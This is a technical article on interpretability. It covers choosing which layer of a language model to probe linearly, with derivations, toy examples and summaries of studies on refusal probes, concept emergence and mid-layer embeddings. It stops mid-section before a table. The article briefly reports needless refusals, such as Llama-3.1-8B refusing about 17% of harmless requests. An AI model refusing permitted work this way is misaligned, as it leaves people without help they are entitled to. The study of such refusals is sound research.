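# Which layer of a language model to probe for behaviour, and when probes transfer across layers

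## What a linear probe reads, and what the final layer is

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes as it turns a prompt into a reply. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the model. They use probes to learn what the activations reveal about a text and to predict what the model is about to do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

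A standard probe reads activations from only one layer, so anyone who wants such a prediction must first pick a layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open chat model, has 32 of them. Published practice varies. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on needless refusals of emotionally worded requests, trained a refusal probe at every layer of two models and kept the best, which was layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 25 in Qwen3-8B, a little over two thirds of the way through each model. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), on how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, used the middle layer of each model as a common reference point. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared all the layers of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B and found that refusals were easiest to predict from the last one.

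### From tokens to logits

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In Qwen3-1.7B that vector has 2,048 coordinates. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in this model. Every layer has two parts, attention and a small neural network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part computes an update and adds it to the vector at every token position:

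h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the update from attention, and m(ℓ) is the update from the MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After layer 20, it is the token's initial vector plus forty updates. An early contribution stays in the sum unless a later update cancels it. The paper reports hints that some components do this, making room for other information.

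The MLP works on each position separately. *Sightline* (2026) notes that attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between token positions, and it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. The read position, which is the token whose activation the probe takes, therefore matters as much as the layer. Most refusal probes read the last token of the prompt. By then attention can have brought in information from the whole request, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the model must produce the next token from the state at this position. A probe can also average activations over several tokens, but that is a different measurement, even at the same layer.

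After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector: roughly, it divides the vector by a measure of its own size and rescales the coordinates. It then multiplies the result by a large matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 152,000 in Qwen3-1.7B):

logits = W · norm(h(L))

Each logit is the score of one candidate for the next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

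"The final layer" can mean the vector before or after normalisation. The choice matters for a probe because normalisation largely removes differences between prompts that lie mainly in the length of their vectors. Kazei stored 29 states per question, the initial vector and one after each of the 28 layers, and the state labelled "layer 28" was already normalised. Repeating the experiment on the raw vector may therefore give somewhat different numbers at that one depth.

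### Training a probe at every layer

The probe computes a score from an activation vector h:

s = w·h + b

The weights w and the offset b are all that it learns. For a refusal probe the training data are N prompts, each with a label y that is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. A logistic function turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and training looks for the w and b that minimise the logistic loss:

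loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the prompts that the model refused. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced such probes on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio point out that minimizing the loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The points where s = 0 form a flat surface that divides the activation space in two, and w points towards the refusal side.

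A layer sweep repeats this at every layer with the same prompts and labels. Kazei takes the state at the last prompt token, puts all coordinates on a common scale, compresses them to 16 principal components, and fits a logistic regression on four fifths of the questions. Kazei then tests the probe on the remaining fifth and repeats the procedure until each fifth has been the test set. The compression reduces overfitting. Kazei had 549 questions that the model either refused or answered wrongly, and with 2,048 coordinates and fewer than 500 training points, a flat surface can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. Rescaling and compression are linear steps, so the whole pipeline still amounts to w·h + b.

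The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher s than a randomly chosen prompt the model did not refuse. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on a threshold or on how common refusals are. Always predicting a wrong answer on Kazei's 549 questions would be 73.2% accurate, so the probe's best accuracy of 89.4% is harder to interpret than its AUROC of 0.944.

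Reporting only the highest point of a layer sweep slightly overstates the probe's performance, because that point is the maximum of many noisy values. Kazei warns that even a probe with no real signal would be expected to show a small positive margin. The curve may also be nearly flat. In this experiment, every layer from 16 to 28 came within one standard deviation of the peak, so layer 28's lead is weak evidence that it is the best layer. A classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 82.0%, so using the activations added 7.4 points.

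Even a large margin does not establish that the model uses what the probe found. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as the main limitation of the method. The probe is trained after the model, and its success is a correlation between activations and labels. This may be tolerable for a monitor that only has to predict refusals, but it matters much more for steering, which adds the direction w to the activations to change the reply.

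### A trained probe at the last layer, and the model's own logits

Reading "the final layer" can mean either training a probe on its activations, as with any other layer, or using the next-token scores the model already computes, which requires no probe training.

Miao and colleagues did the latter alongside their probes. They fixed two equally large sets of tokens, one typical of refusals and one of compliance, and computed a refusal margin from the logits at the end of the prompt:

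M = log Σ exp(logits of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance tokens)

A positive margin means that the model favours a refusing first token. If each set held a single token, the margin would reduce to (u − v)·norm(h(L)), where u and v are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding. This is also a linear probe, with weights fixed by the model's training. A probe trained on the same normalised vector can learn that direction or any other, so it should do at least as well given enough labelled data, though the unembedding direction could do better when there is very little.

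The logits, however, concern only the next token, while a refusal is a property of the whole reply. Kazei pushed the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal until every reply opened with a typical refusal token, yet only about a third of the replies were refusals. The rest went back to giving an answer. This intervention was artificial, and the opening is probably a better guide on ordinary prompts. Still, the experiment is a reason to distinguish the two senses in which the final layer can "lose" something, and to check which one an author means.

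### Present, or linearly accessible

Strictly speaking, any information about a coming refusal that is present at one layer was already present at every earlier layer. Each layer computes its output from the states it receives, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) stresses that the residual stream is the only channel between layers. The states after layer 10, taken over all token positions together, therefore contain everything about the prompt that layer 11 can use, and layer 11 cannot add to it. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality.

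Later layers also seem to lose little information about the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, random initial weights and ordinary gradient training. The result can fail for models that are quantised (stored with coarsely rounded numbers) or built by hand to give different prompts the same vector, but billions of comparisons on six real models found no two prompts that shared one. If the last vector identifies the prompt, in principle it determines every property of the prompt. It also determines whether the model will refuse, provided the model generates its replies without randomness.

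So presence hardly distinguishes one layer from another. What varies is whether a simple classifier can get at the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw bytes of the image file: the printout contains at least as much information, but nobody would spot the lion in it in time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the intuition into a definition. They fix a family V of permitted predictors and measure how far an observation X lowers the best achievable prediction loss for Y:

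I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Each H_V is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in the family V can reach, without X in the first term and with it in the second. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two terms is ordinary mutual information, which no computation on X can increase. If V is restricted, computation can increase the difference, just as decrypting a message makes it more useful to a reader. When V is the set of logistic probes described above, H_V(Y | X) is the expected log loss of the best probe. A layer sweep therefore estimates how much information about the label a linear classifier can use at each depth.

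Four short sentences are enough to show how a layer makes information linearly accessible. Let x₁ be 1 if the underlying claim is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The sentence is false when exactly one of the two is 1, a relation called exclusive or (XOR).

| Sentence | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ = x₁x₂ | False? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
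| Paris is in Spain | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Suppose an early layer holds only x₁ and x₂. Together they determine the answer, but no straight line through the square formed by the four points separates the two false sentences from the two true ones. For any weights w₁ and w₂, the false sentences score w₁ and w₂, and the true ones score 0 and w₁ + w₂ (leaving out b, which shifts all scores equally). When each true sentence is compared with each false one, the true sentence scores higher in two of the four pairs, counting ties as half, so every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

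Suppose the next layer's MLP writes the product x₁x₂ into a third coordinate, x₃, using a single unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The probe s = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.5 then gives +0.5 to both false sentences and −0.5 to both true ones, so AUROC rises to 1.0, although the layer has added no information. If a later layer subtracts x₃ again, AUROC returns to 0.5 even though x₁ and x₂ are intact. A drop in AUROC during a layer sweep is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost information.

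A more flexible probe could compute the product itself and would score 1.0 at the early layer too, but that score would partly reflect the probe's computation. Belinkov reviews experiments in which flexible probes memorised random labels more readily than linear ones, which is one argument for keeping the probe simple.

Chat prompts normally end in the same formatting token. In models such as Llama and Qwen, that token's initial vector is the same whatever the user asked, so a probe on it can do no better than guessing. As attention copies information from earlier tokens, information about the request increases at this position, even though the total over all positions cannot. The rise in probe accuracy early in a layer sweep may come from this copying or from a change in how the information is represented, as in the XOR example, and the accuracy curve alone is not enough to determine which.

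A claim such as "refusal is linearly accessible at layer 22" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the setting. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such claims should always name the model, the layer, the property, the data and the error one will tolerate.

### Concept probes, behaviour probes and four views

Probes can predict concepts or behaviours. A concept probe's labels describe the input, whatever the model does with it. For example, one of Kazei's probes predicts whether a question is about something that happened after the model's training data ended. A behaviour probe's labels record what the model did, such as whether it refused or gave a wrong answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, the concept probe peaked at layer 13 and the behaviour probe at layer 28. This suggests that the behaviour is best probed at a later layer than the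 concept, but the layers that did about as well as each peak overlap (10 to 20 for the concept, 16 to 28 for the behaviour), and the concept could be identified from the question's wording alone in 95.2% of cases.

The two kinds are easy to confuse when the labels mostly agree. Models refuse most harmful requests, so a probe for harm will also predict refusal fairly well, except when the model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. In tests by Miao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 17% of harmless, plainly worded requests, and a perfect harm detector would get all of those wrong. *Risk and Refusal* deliberately derives a direction from concept labels (harmful and harmless instructions) and then tests whether that direction predicts actual refusals.

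Researchers disagree about which layer to probe. Some probe the final layers, because any information that shapes the next token must by then be in a form the unembedding can use. Others prefer intermediate layers, where many properties are easiest to separate and the vector has not yet been reshaped around the next token. A third group chooses the layer based on the property being predicted, typically probing earlier layers for concepts and later ones for behaviour. A fourth group probes several layers at once and learns from the training data how much weight to give each.

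## The case for probing the final layers

The main reason to probe the final layers is that the unembedding and a linear probe both compute weighted sums of an activation's coordinates, so a property that shapes the next token should be easy to probe at the end of the model. Supporters can also point to experiments in which probes improve with depth and studies in which some concepts emerge late.

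### Image classifiers

The earliest evidence comes from Alain and Bengio, whose probes on image classifiers became more accurate at almost every step from input to output. They probed ResNet-50, among other networks. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and, like a language model, adds the output of each block of layers to a running sum. A probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error was 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, by one percentage point.

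This improvement may come partly from the later probes having more inputs. Later blocks of ResNet-50 have more channels, and Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to one number, so the probe on the first block had 256 inputs and the probe on the last had 2,048. However, the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so the number of inputs cannot explain all of the improvement. The residual stream of a language model has the same width at every layer, so probes at different layers have the same number of inputs.

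The result is harder to apply to language models, because the probes predicted the same 1,000 classes that ResNet-50 had learned to predict. Alain and Bengio attribute the pattern to the training loss, which pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and they regard any separability in the layers below as a by-product. Training is not the only cause, since in a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The equivalent for a language model would be a probe that predicts the next token. The result gives no direct reason to expect the same curve for a property that the model never had to output, such as whether a request is harmful. Alain and Bengio also mention the familiar view that an image network's last layers are specific to its training dataset and need retraining for a new one, which would count against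 probing them.

### The choice between two tokens

For next tokens themselves, there is an exact result. Let h be the last normalised activation at the read position, and let u_t be the row of the unembedding that belongs to token t. The softmax gives token t the probability

p(t) = exp(u_t·h) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(u_v·h) over all tokens v

Z is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

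log [p(a) / p(b)] = u_a·h − u_b·h = (u_a − u_b)·h

The right-hand side is a linear probe with weights w = u_a − u_b and offset 0. The result is exact and holds however the model computed h.

An invented model with two-coordinate activations and a three-token vocabulary shows how this works. Its unembedding rows are (1, 0.5) for "Sorry", (0.2, 1.1) for "Sure" and (0.5, −1) for "The". The table gives the results for two prompts with different last activations.

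| | h = (2, 1) | h = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Sorry" | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Logit of "Sure" | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Logit of "The" | 0 | −1.5 |
| Probability of "Sorry" | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "Sure" | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| log [p(Sorry) / p(Sure)] | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The probe's weights are (1, 0.5) − (0.2, 1.1) = (0.8, −0.6). On the first prompt it computes 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, and on the second 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4. These are the log ratios in the bottom row. The third token takes some of the probability but doesn't affect the ratio.

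The result needs small adjustments in practice. Normalisation divides the activation by its size, which changes the magnitude of the score but not its sign. A probe that reads the last activation before normalisation can therefore still use a flat surface to separate the prompts where "Sorry" is more likely than "Sure" from those where "Sure" is more likely, but it may rank the prompts differently. A refusal can also begin with any of several tokens. The refusal margin of Miao and colleagues pools such tokens, so it is not exactly linear in h, but it is close to linear when one refusal token and one compliance token dominate.

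No such identity holds at an earlier layer. In a 28-layer model, eight more rounds of attention and MLPs lie between layer 20 and the logits, so the log ratio is a complicated function of the layer 20 states. A linear probe may still work well there, but only an experiment can establish that.

### Theories of linear concepts

Researchers have extended this result from pairs of tokens to concepts. In Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, a concept is something that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as whether a word is male or female. The concept defines pairs of tokens: "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", the French "roi" and "reine". It has a linear representation in the unembedding if the difference u_queen − u_king points in the same direction as u_woman − u_man and all the other differences.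 Call that direction g. If the next token is one of the two in a pair, the log-odds between them are then

α g·h

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The same probe direction therefore works for every pair. Park and colleagues consider g cleaner than a trained probe in one respect. If French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for gender could learn to rely partly on the language, whereas g would not.

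Only experiments can show whether the differences line up. Park and colleagues found common directions for various concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including gender and the step from English to French. According to Lee and colleagues, the relation between a part and its whole was an exception. So even at the last layer, linearity is guaranteed only for a single pair of tokens, not for a concept that covers many pairs.

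Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer two explanations of why the differences would align in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They describe both the context and the next token with a list of binary concepts. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word concerns royalty but not its gender, while the next token determines both.

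Jiang and colleagues' first explanation concerns contexts that leave gender open. Let Δ₁ be the difference between the unembedding rows of "queen" and "king", and Δ₂ the difference between those of "woman" and "man". By the identity above, Δ₁·h and Δ₂·h are the model's log-odds for the female word over the male word in each pair. Suppose both log-odds equal the same constant in every such context. Then (Δ₁ − Δ₂)·h = 0 for the activation h in each of these contexts, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ have the same projection onto the space that these activations span. The supposition holds if the concepts are statistically independent and the model has learned the right probabilities. They acknowledge that this is a restrictive condition.

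The other explanation starts from contexts that do make gender clear. If the ruler is clearly a woman, the model should give "king" a probability near zero, which means making Δ₁·h ever larger. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent then turns the differences for all pairs towards a single direction, so that the cosine between any two of them approaches 1. The proof uses a simplified loss with just two contexts, one for each value of the concept, and trains only the unembedding while keeping the activations fixed, whereas real training changes both. Linear directions still emerged in simulations on data from their own model of concepts, and tests on LLaMA-2 confirmed some of the theory's predictions.

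The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem that links linear structure to what a model predicts. If several models produce the same output distribution, then under certain conditions a linear property of this kind holds in all of them or in none, so it would not be just an accident of one training run.

These theories cover fewer concepts than a probe builder might want. Park and colleagues assume that you can tell a concept's value from the token the model outputs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that a concept such as truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of tokens. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), no longer requires a concept to have a natural opposite, so the theory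 can handle whether the output is about an animal, but that is still a property of the output.

The theories are also about the last layer only. They define the model by a softmax over products of context vectors and unembedding vectors, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same definition. Lee and colleagues warn that using these guarantees to justify a linear probe at an intermediate layer goes beyond what the proofs establish. This favours the last layer only weakly, because the lack of a theorem about an intermediate layer is no evidence that a probe there will do worse.

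### Properties that the next token does not reveal

Most behaviours that people want to predict take more than one token. The probability of a whole reply is a product with one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(reply) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ given y₁) + … + log p(yₙ given y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The activation at the end of the prompt, h₁, produces only the first term through the unembedding. Each later term comes from its own activation, which the model computes after choosing the preceding tokens. The probability of a refusal is the total probability of all replies that refuse, and the derivation does not imply that the log-odds of that total are linear in h₁.

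The refusal "I can't help with that" and the answer "I would start with the fuse box" both begin with "I". At the end of the prompt, the unembedding has to score "I" against other openings, which doesn't require distinguishing the two replies. That distinction can be made at the next position. Kazei's steering experiment shows an extreme case of this difference between how a reply opens and whether it answers, since most replies opened like a refusal and then gave an answer.

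The architecture adds to the problem because the last layer's output at each position feeds only the unembedding. When the model processes later tokens, attention can read what earlier layers computed at that position, but not the last layer's output. Information needed only for later tokens must therefore be available below the last layer, and next-token prediction does not train the last layer to preserve it. The information may remain in the residual stream anyway, and the late peaks that some studies report for refusals and tool calls suggest that it often does.

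The final layers are even less suited to probing for a concept that has no influence on the next token. In the invented model, moving h from (2, 1) to (5, 5) leaves the log ratio of "Sorry" to "Sure" at 1.0, because the move is at right angles to the probe's weights. A concept could lie along that direction without affecting this choice, though it would change the score of "The". Real vocabularies are so large that every direction almost certainly changes the ratio between some pair of tokens. If so, two prompts with identical next-token probabilities must have identical last normalised activations, and a concept that changed none of those probabilities would leave no trace in h. Most properties of a prompt probably shift the scores of some unlikely tokens a little, which is enough for the final vector to identify the prompt, but such a faint trace may be hard for a linear probe to find.

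The argument is therefore strongest for a behaviour that the next token determines, such as answering "yes" or "no" on request. It is weaker for a refusal that can begin in many ways, and it barely applies to a concept that the reply never needs to express.

### Where concepts emerge

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families, using nine datasets on facts, emotion and reasoning. They conclude that simple concepts emerge in shallow layers and complex ones only in deeper layers. For instance, probe accuracy on statements about cities rose sharply and then stayed close to perfect, while accuracy on counterfactual statements improved only in deeper layers and remained lower.

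Two of the three datasets that Jin and colleagues class as complex do not fit the conclusion well. Accuracy on StrategyQA, which requires multi-step reasoning, and Coinflip, another reasoning task, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The classification is also partly circular, because they call a dataset easy when a probe already does well on it at an early or middle layer. Their independent measure of difficulty, the average accuracy of three chat models on the same items, gives a different order. The chat models did worse on CommonClaim (65%) and sarcasm (66%), which are classed as easy, than on the counterfactual statements (71%), which are classed as complex. The results are good evidence that very early layers are a poor choice for some concepts, but they do not establish that the last layer is a good one.

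In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) make a more direct case for late emergence. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and repeated the work on Llama-3.2-1B. For each of four concepts, they took 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts and trained probes on the last token's activation at every layer, keeping a fifth of the texts for testing. They looked for what they call the belief layer, where the average probe score of the positive examples rises most steeply. The table lists these layers and the probe's accuracy at each, compared with 50% for guessing.

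| Concept | Positive and negative examples | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | toxic sentences and their detoxified versions | layer 22, 90.0% | layer 14, 90.9% |
| Sentiment | favourable and unfavourable film reviews | layer 21, 80.1% | layer 15, 63.0% |
| Reasoning | questions that need several facts or only one | layer 15, 87.6% | layer 9, 76.5% |
| Truthfulness | true and false statements | layer 14, 88.2% | layer 1, 55.2% |

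In Gemma-2-2B, the belief layers for toxicity and sentiment are more than four fifths of the way through the model, while those for the other two concepts are a little past the middle. The belief layer for toxicity is also late in the smaller model, but that model's probes for sentiment and truthfulness perform too close to chance for their belief layers to be very informative.

Palit and colleagues wanted the belief layer to be the one where the model is actively building the concept, and required only that probe accuracy there be close to its peak. They deliberately avoided picking the most accurate layer, since a probe on a late layer can be accurate merely because the residual stream has carried the information up from below. The steepest rise in the score is an uncertain guide to where the model builds the concept. The score is the product of a direction and an activation vector, so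 it also grows if the vectors get longer, and the average over positive examples does not show whether the scores of negative examples rose too.

Probes could already detect toxicity from the early layers of both models. Palit and colleagues broke down the computation in Gemma-2-2B into simple features and found two in the first layer that respond to slurs and expletives. Each was active in about half of the prompts, and they accounted for much of the probe's score. Someone who wanted to detect toxic text could therefore probe well before layer 22.

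The same study tested how closely a late concept depends on the next token. On 50 prompts per concept, Palit and colleagues traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the model's top-ranked next token. Removing the features that mattered only for the toxicity score cut its average at layer 22 from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the top-ranked token on any prompt. Removing those that mattered only for the token changed it on every prompt and left the toxicity score at 101.8. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the features that mattered only for the probe's score changed the token in 25% of cases.

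This result weakens the argument from the unembedding, but it is not evidence against late probes themselves. Toxicity was easy to read at layer 22, yet much of the signal there had no visible effect on which token came next. The pressure to produce that token therefore probably does not fully explain why toxicity was readable so late. The test checked only whether the top-ranked token changed, so it would have missed smaller changes in the probabilities.

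Researchers studying the personas that models adopt have also claimed that a property is concentrated in the late layers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) cites two such studies from 2025. Cintas and colleagues found that personas separate most clearly in deeper layers, and Ju and colleagues found the personality of a model's responses mainly in the middle and upper layers. Harada and Hamada got a different result with the 60 items of a standard personality questionnaire. They trained probes to tell which of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, an item describes. In all the models they tested, accuracy rose steeply to a high level by a relative depth of about 0.2 and stayed high through the final layers.

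Harada and Hamada suggest that a model may recognise a trait in a text in its early layers, but depend more on later layers to express a persona in a reply. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it because they did not probe for expressed personas in the same models.

In the paper's own curves, no layer after the first fifth stands out, so a final-layer probe would have lost little accuracy. The prompt may have helped the final layer, though, because it told the model to answer with the name of the trait, which made the probe's label the correct next token. The last layer is most likely to keep information linearly readable when the model needs it to predict the next token, so accuracy there might have fallen if the prompt had asked for something else.

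## The case for probing intermediate layers

The argument from the unembedding applies to properties that decide the next token. Most probes predict something else, such as the topic of a text or whether a prompt looks like a test. For these labels, a probe on a middle layer is often more accurate than one on the last layer. The size of the difference depends a good deal on how the experimenter reads the activations, and researchers disagree about why accuracy falls towards the last layer.

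### Text embeddings from every layer

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the layers of several kinds of language model as sources of text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text. They tested Pythia and Llama 3, two families of transformers that predict the next token, and BERT, an older transformer that processes the whole text at once and is trained to fill in masked words. They also tested Mamba, which has a recurrent state in place of attention, and versions of Llama 3 adapted to use context from both directions.

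The comparison used 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the model. Choosing the best of many intermediate layers after seeing the test results could explain some of a 2% gain, but is unlikely to explain a 16% gain.

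Only ten of the 32 tasks involve training a classifier on single texts. Most of the others cluster texts, rank them or score how similar two texts are by comparing embeddings directly, usually by the angle between them. That angle depends on components of the embeddings that a linear probe can ignore. For example, two texts with embeddings (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, yet a probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If the last layers add a large component that all texts share, similarity scores become less informative, but a linear probe may remain just as accurate. The averages over all 32 tasks may therefore exaggerate how much using an intermediate layer would improve a probe.

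### Compression in the middle of the model

Skean and colleagues explain the advantage through compression. They stack the token vectors of a prompt into a matrix Z, with one row per token, and compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. These measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing every eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the entropy of the shares measures how widely the tokens spread:

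S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

S is 0.69 if two directions have half each, 0.33 if one has 90% and the other 10%, and 0 if a single direction has everything. A low value means that the layer's token representations lie mostly along a few directions.

In Pythia-410M, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. The drop is greater in larger Pythia models and grows during training. Skean and colleagues conclude that the middle layers filter out noise while keeping what matters about the text, and that they balance the two better than earlier or later layers do.

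Several of Skean and colleagues' results fit this account poorly. Entropy stays high throughout BERT and fairly flat across Mamba, but intermediate layers beat the last layer in those models too, so the advantage does not require a drop in entropy. Under idealised assumptions, one of their theorems links low entropy within prompts to a smaller spread between prompts, which should make texts harder to tell apart. The idea of a balance is compatible with either outcome, so it does not predict which layer will be best. Entropy and related measures correlate strongly with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, but two quantities that both change smoothly with depth will often correlate whatever the cause. They leave the cause of the compression to future research.

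The entropy may also reflect the lengths of the vectors more than their content. In a prompt of 50 tokens, a vector ten times as long as each of the others accounts for two thirds of the total squared length, and this alone lowers the entropy. Skean and colleagues found that the drop appears where the model adds an update to the residual stream, while the outputs of attention and the MLP are only mildly compressed before that addition. A few very long vectors in the residual stream would produce this pattern, although other explanations are possible.

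Skean and colleagues compared language models with image models and concluded that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece from the ones before it, is the driving factor behind the middle-layer peak. On ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, probe accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE. It peaked in the middle of AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text token by token. BERT again complicates the explanation, because its training is not autoregressive.

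### Specialisation in the next token

An alternative explanation is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. Skean and colleagues mention in passing that the last layer can become too specialised in its training objective, but they do not test this.

If two favourable film reviews are cut off, one just before a noun and the other just before a full stop, an intermediate layer can represent them similarly. The last layer has to give them quite different vectors, because the unembedding must turn one into a high score for a noun and the other into a high score for the full stop. The late layers therefore add variation unrelated to sentiment.

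A linear probe can still read sentiment by giving this variation zero weight. But it has to learn which directions to ignore, and with few training examples it can get this wrong. In the invented example below, the first coordinate records sentiment and the second reflects the next word. The probe trains on only one favourable and one unfavourable review, and by chance the second coordinate is positive for the favourable review and negative for the other.

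| | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable training review | (1, 0.3) | (1, 3) |
| Unfavourable training review | (−1, −0.3) | (−1, −3) |
| Direction the probe learns | (1, 0.3) | (1, 3) |
| New favourable review | (1, −0.3) | (1, −3) |
| Score of the new review | 0.91 | −8 |

A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights learns a direction proportional to the difference between the two training vectors. At the last layer, this direction mostly represents the next word, so the probe misclassifies the new review as unfavourable. With more training reviews, the second coordinate would no longer correlate with sentiment, and the probe would learn a weight near zero for it.

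Late layers could also overwrite the sentiment signal, either by cancelling it or by writing next-token information along the same direction, and more labels would not fix this. Overwriting is therefore the likelier cause if the gap between the middle and the last layer persists as the training set grows. If the gap closes, the cause is more likely to be added variation.

### Finetuning moves the best layer to the end

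Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran an experiment on images that supports the specialisation account. They probed every layer of an 86-million-parameter vision transformer, trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet-21K, on four other datasets. The last layer did well on flowers and ordinary photographs, which resemble the training data, but intermediate layers did better on photographs with altered contrast or added noise. When they finetuned the model on each dataset and probed it again, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers.

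The architecture and the classes stayed the same, but the output that the model had learned to produce changed. This reconciles the case for intermediate layers with the results of Alain and Bengio, whose probes predicted the same classes that their network had learned to output. The same may hold for language models when the label is close to what the model has to write next, but that extrapolates from one small image model and four datasets.

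The same study shows that autoregressive training cannot be the whole explanation. On Quickdraw, a set of simple drawings, intermediate layers clearly beat the last layer in all four families of image model, including ViT and DINOv2. In Skean and colleagues' tests, accuracy for those two families rose all the way to the last layer. Those tests used ImageNet-1k, which is part of ImageNet-21K, the dataset Odonnat and colleagues' ViT models were trained on. The match between the probe's task and the training data seems to matter at least as much as the training objective. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted copies, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse.

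Across 18 image datasets, probing the best place in the network instead of the end of the last layer helped more on harder datasets (a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between gain and difficulty). Difficulty here is the error rate of the ordinary last-layer probe, so part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a probe that is wrong 1% of the time has little room to improve. For images, the last layer was still most often the best depth, provided that the probe read a point inside that layer's MLP.

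Odonnat and colleagues point to two effects that earlier research found in image classifiers. In neural collapse, the last layers move the representations of all examples in a class towards a single point. In the tunnel effect, late layers compress classes that were already linearly separable, and the network then performs worse on unfamiliar data. In both cases, the late layers specialise in the training labels. Odonnat and colleagues caution that this research mostly concerned networks trained for a single task, not large pretrained models.

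### Depth, and the place inside the layer

Odonnat and colleagues compared probes across the layers of language models and at different places within each layer. They read eight places per layer: the normalised input to attention, the output of attention, the running sum after adding that output, the normalised version of this sum, three points in the MLP, and the residual stream after the whole layer. They used nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 284 layers in total, and 24 tasks in 31 languages. The tasks include identifying the topic of a news article, the sentiment of a review or whether a comment is sarcastic. This gives 54,528 combinations of layer, place and task, consistent with the more than 54,000 evaluations they report.

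The normalised sum taken between attention and the MLP, labelled LN2, did best. For each model, the table gives the average accuracy of a probe on the residual stream after the last layer, then the change in percentage points when the probe reads from elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, "60% depth" is the nineteenth of 32 layers.

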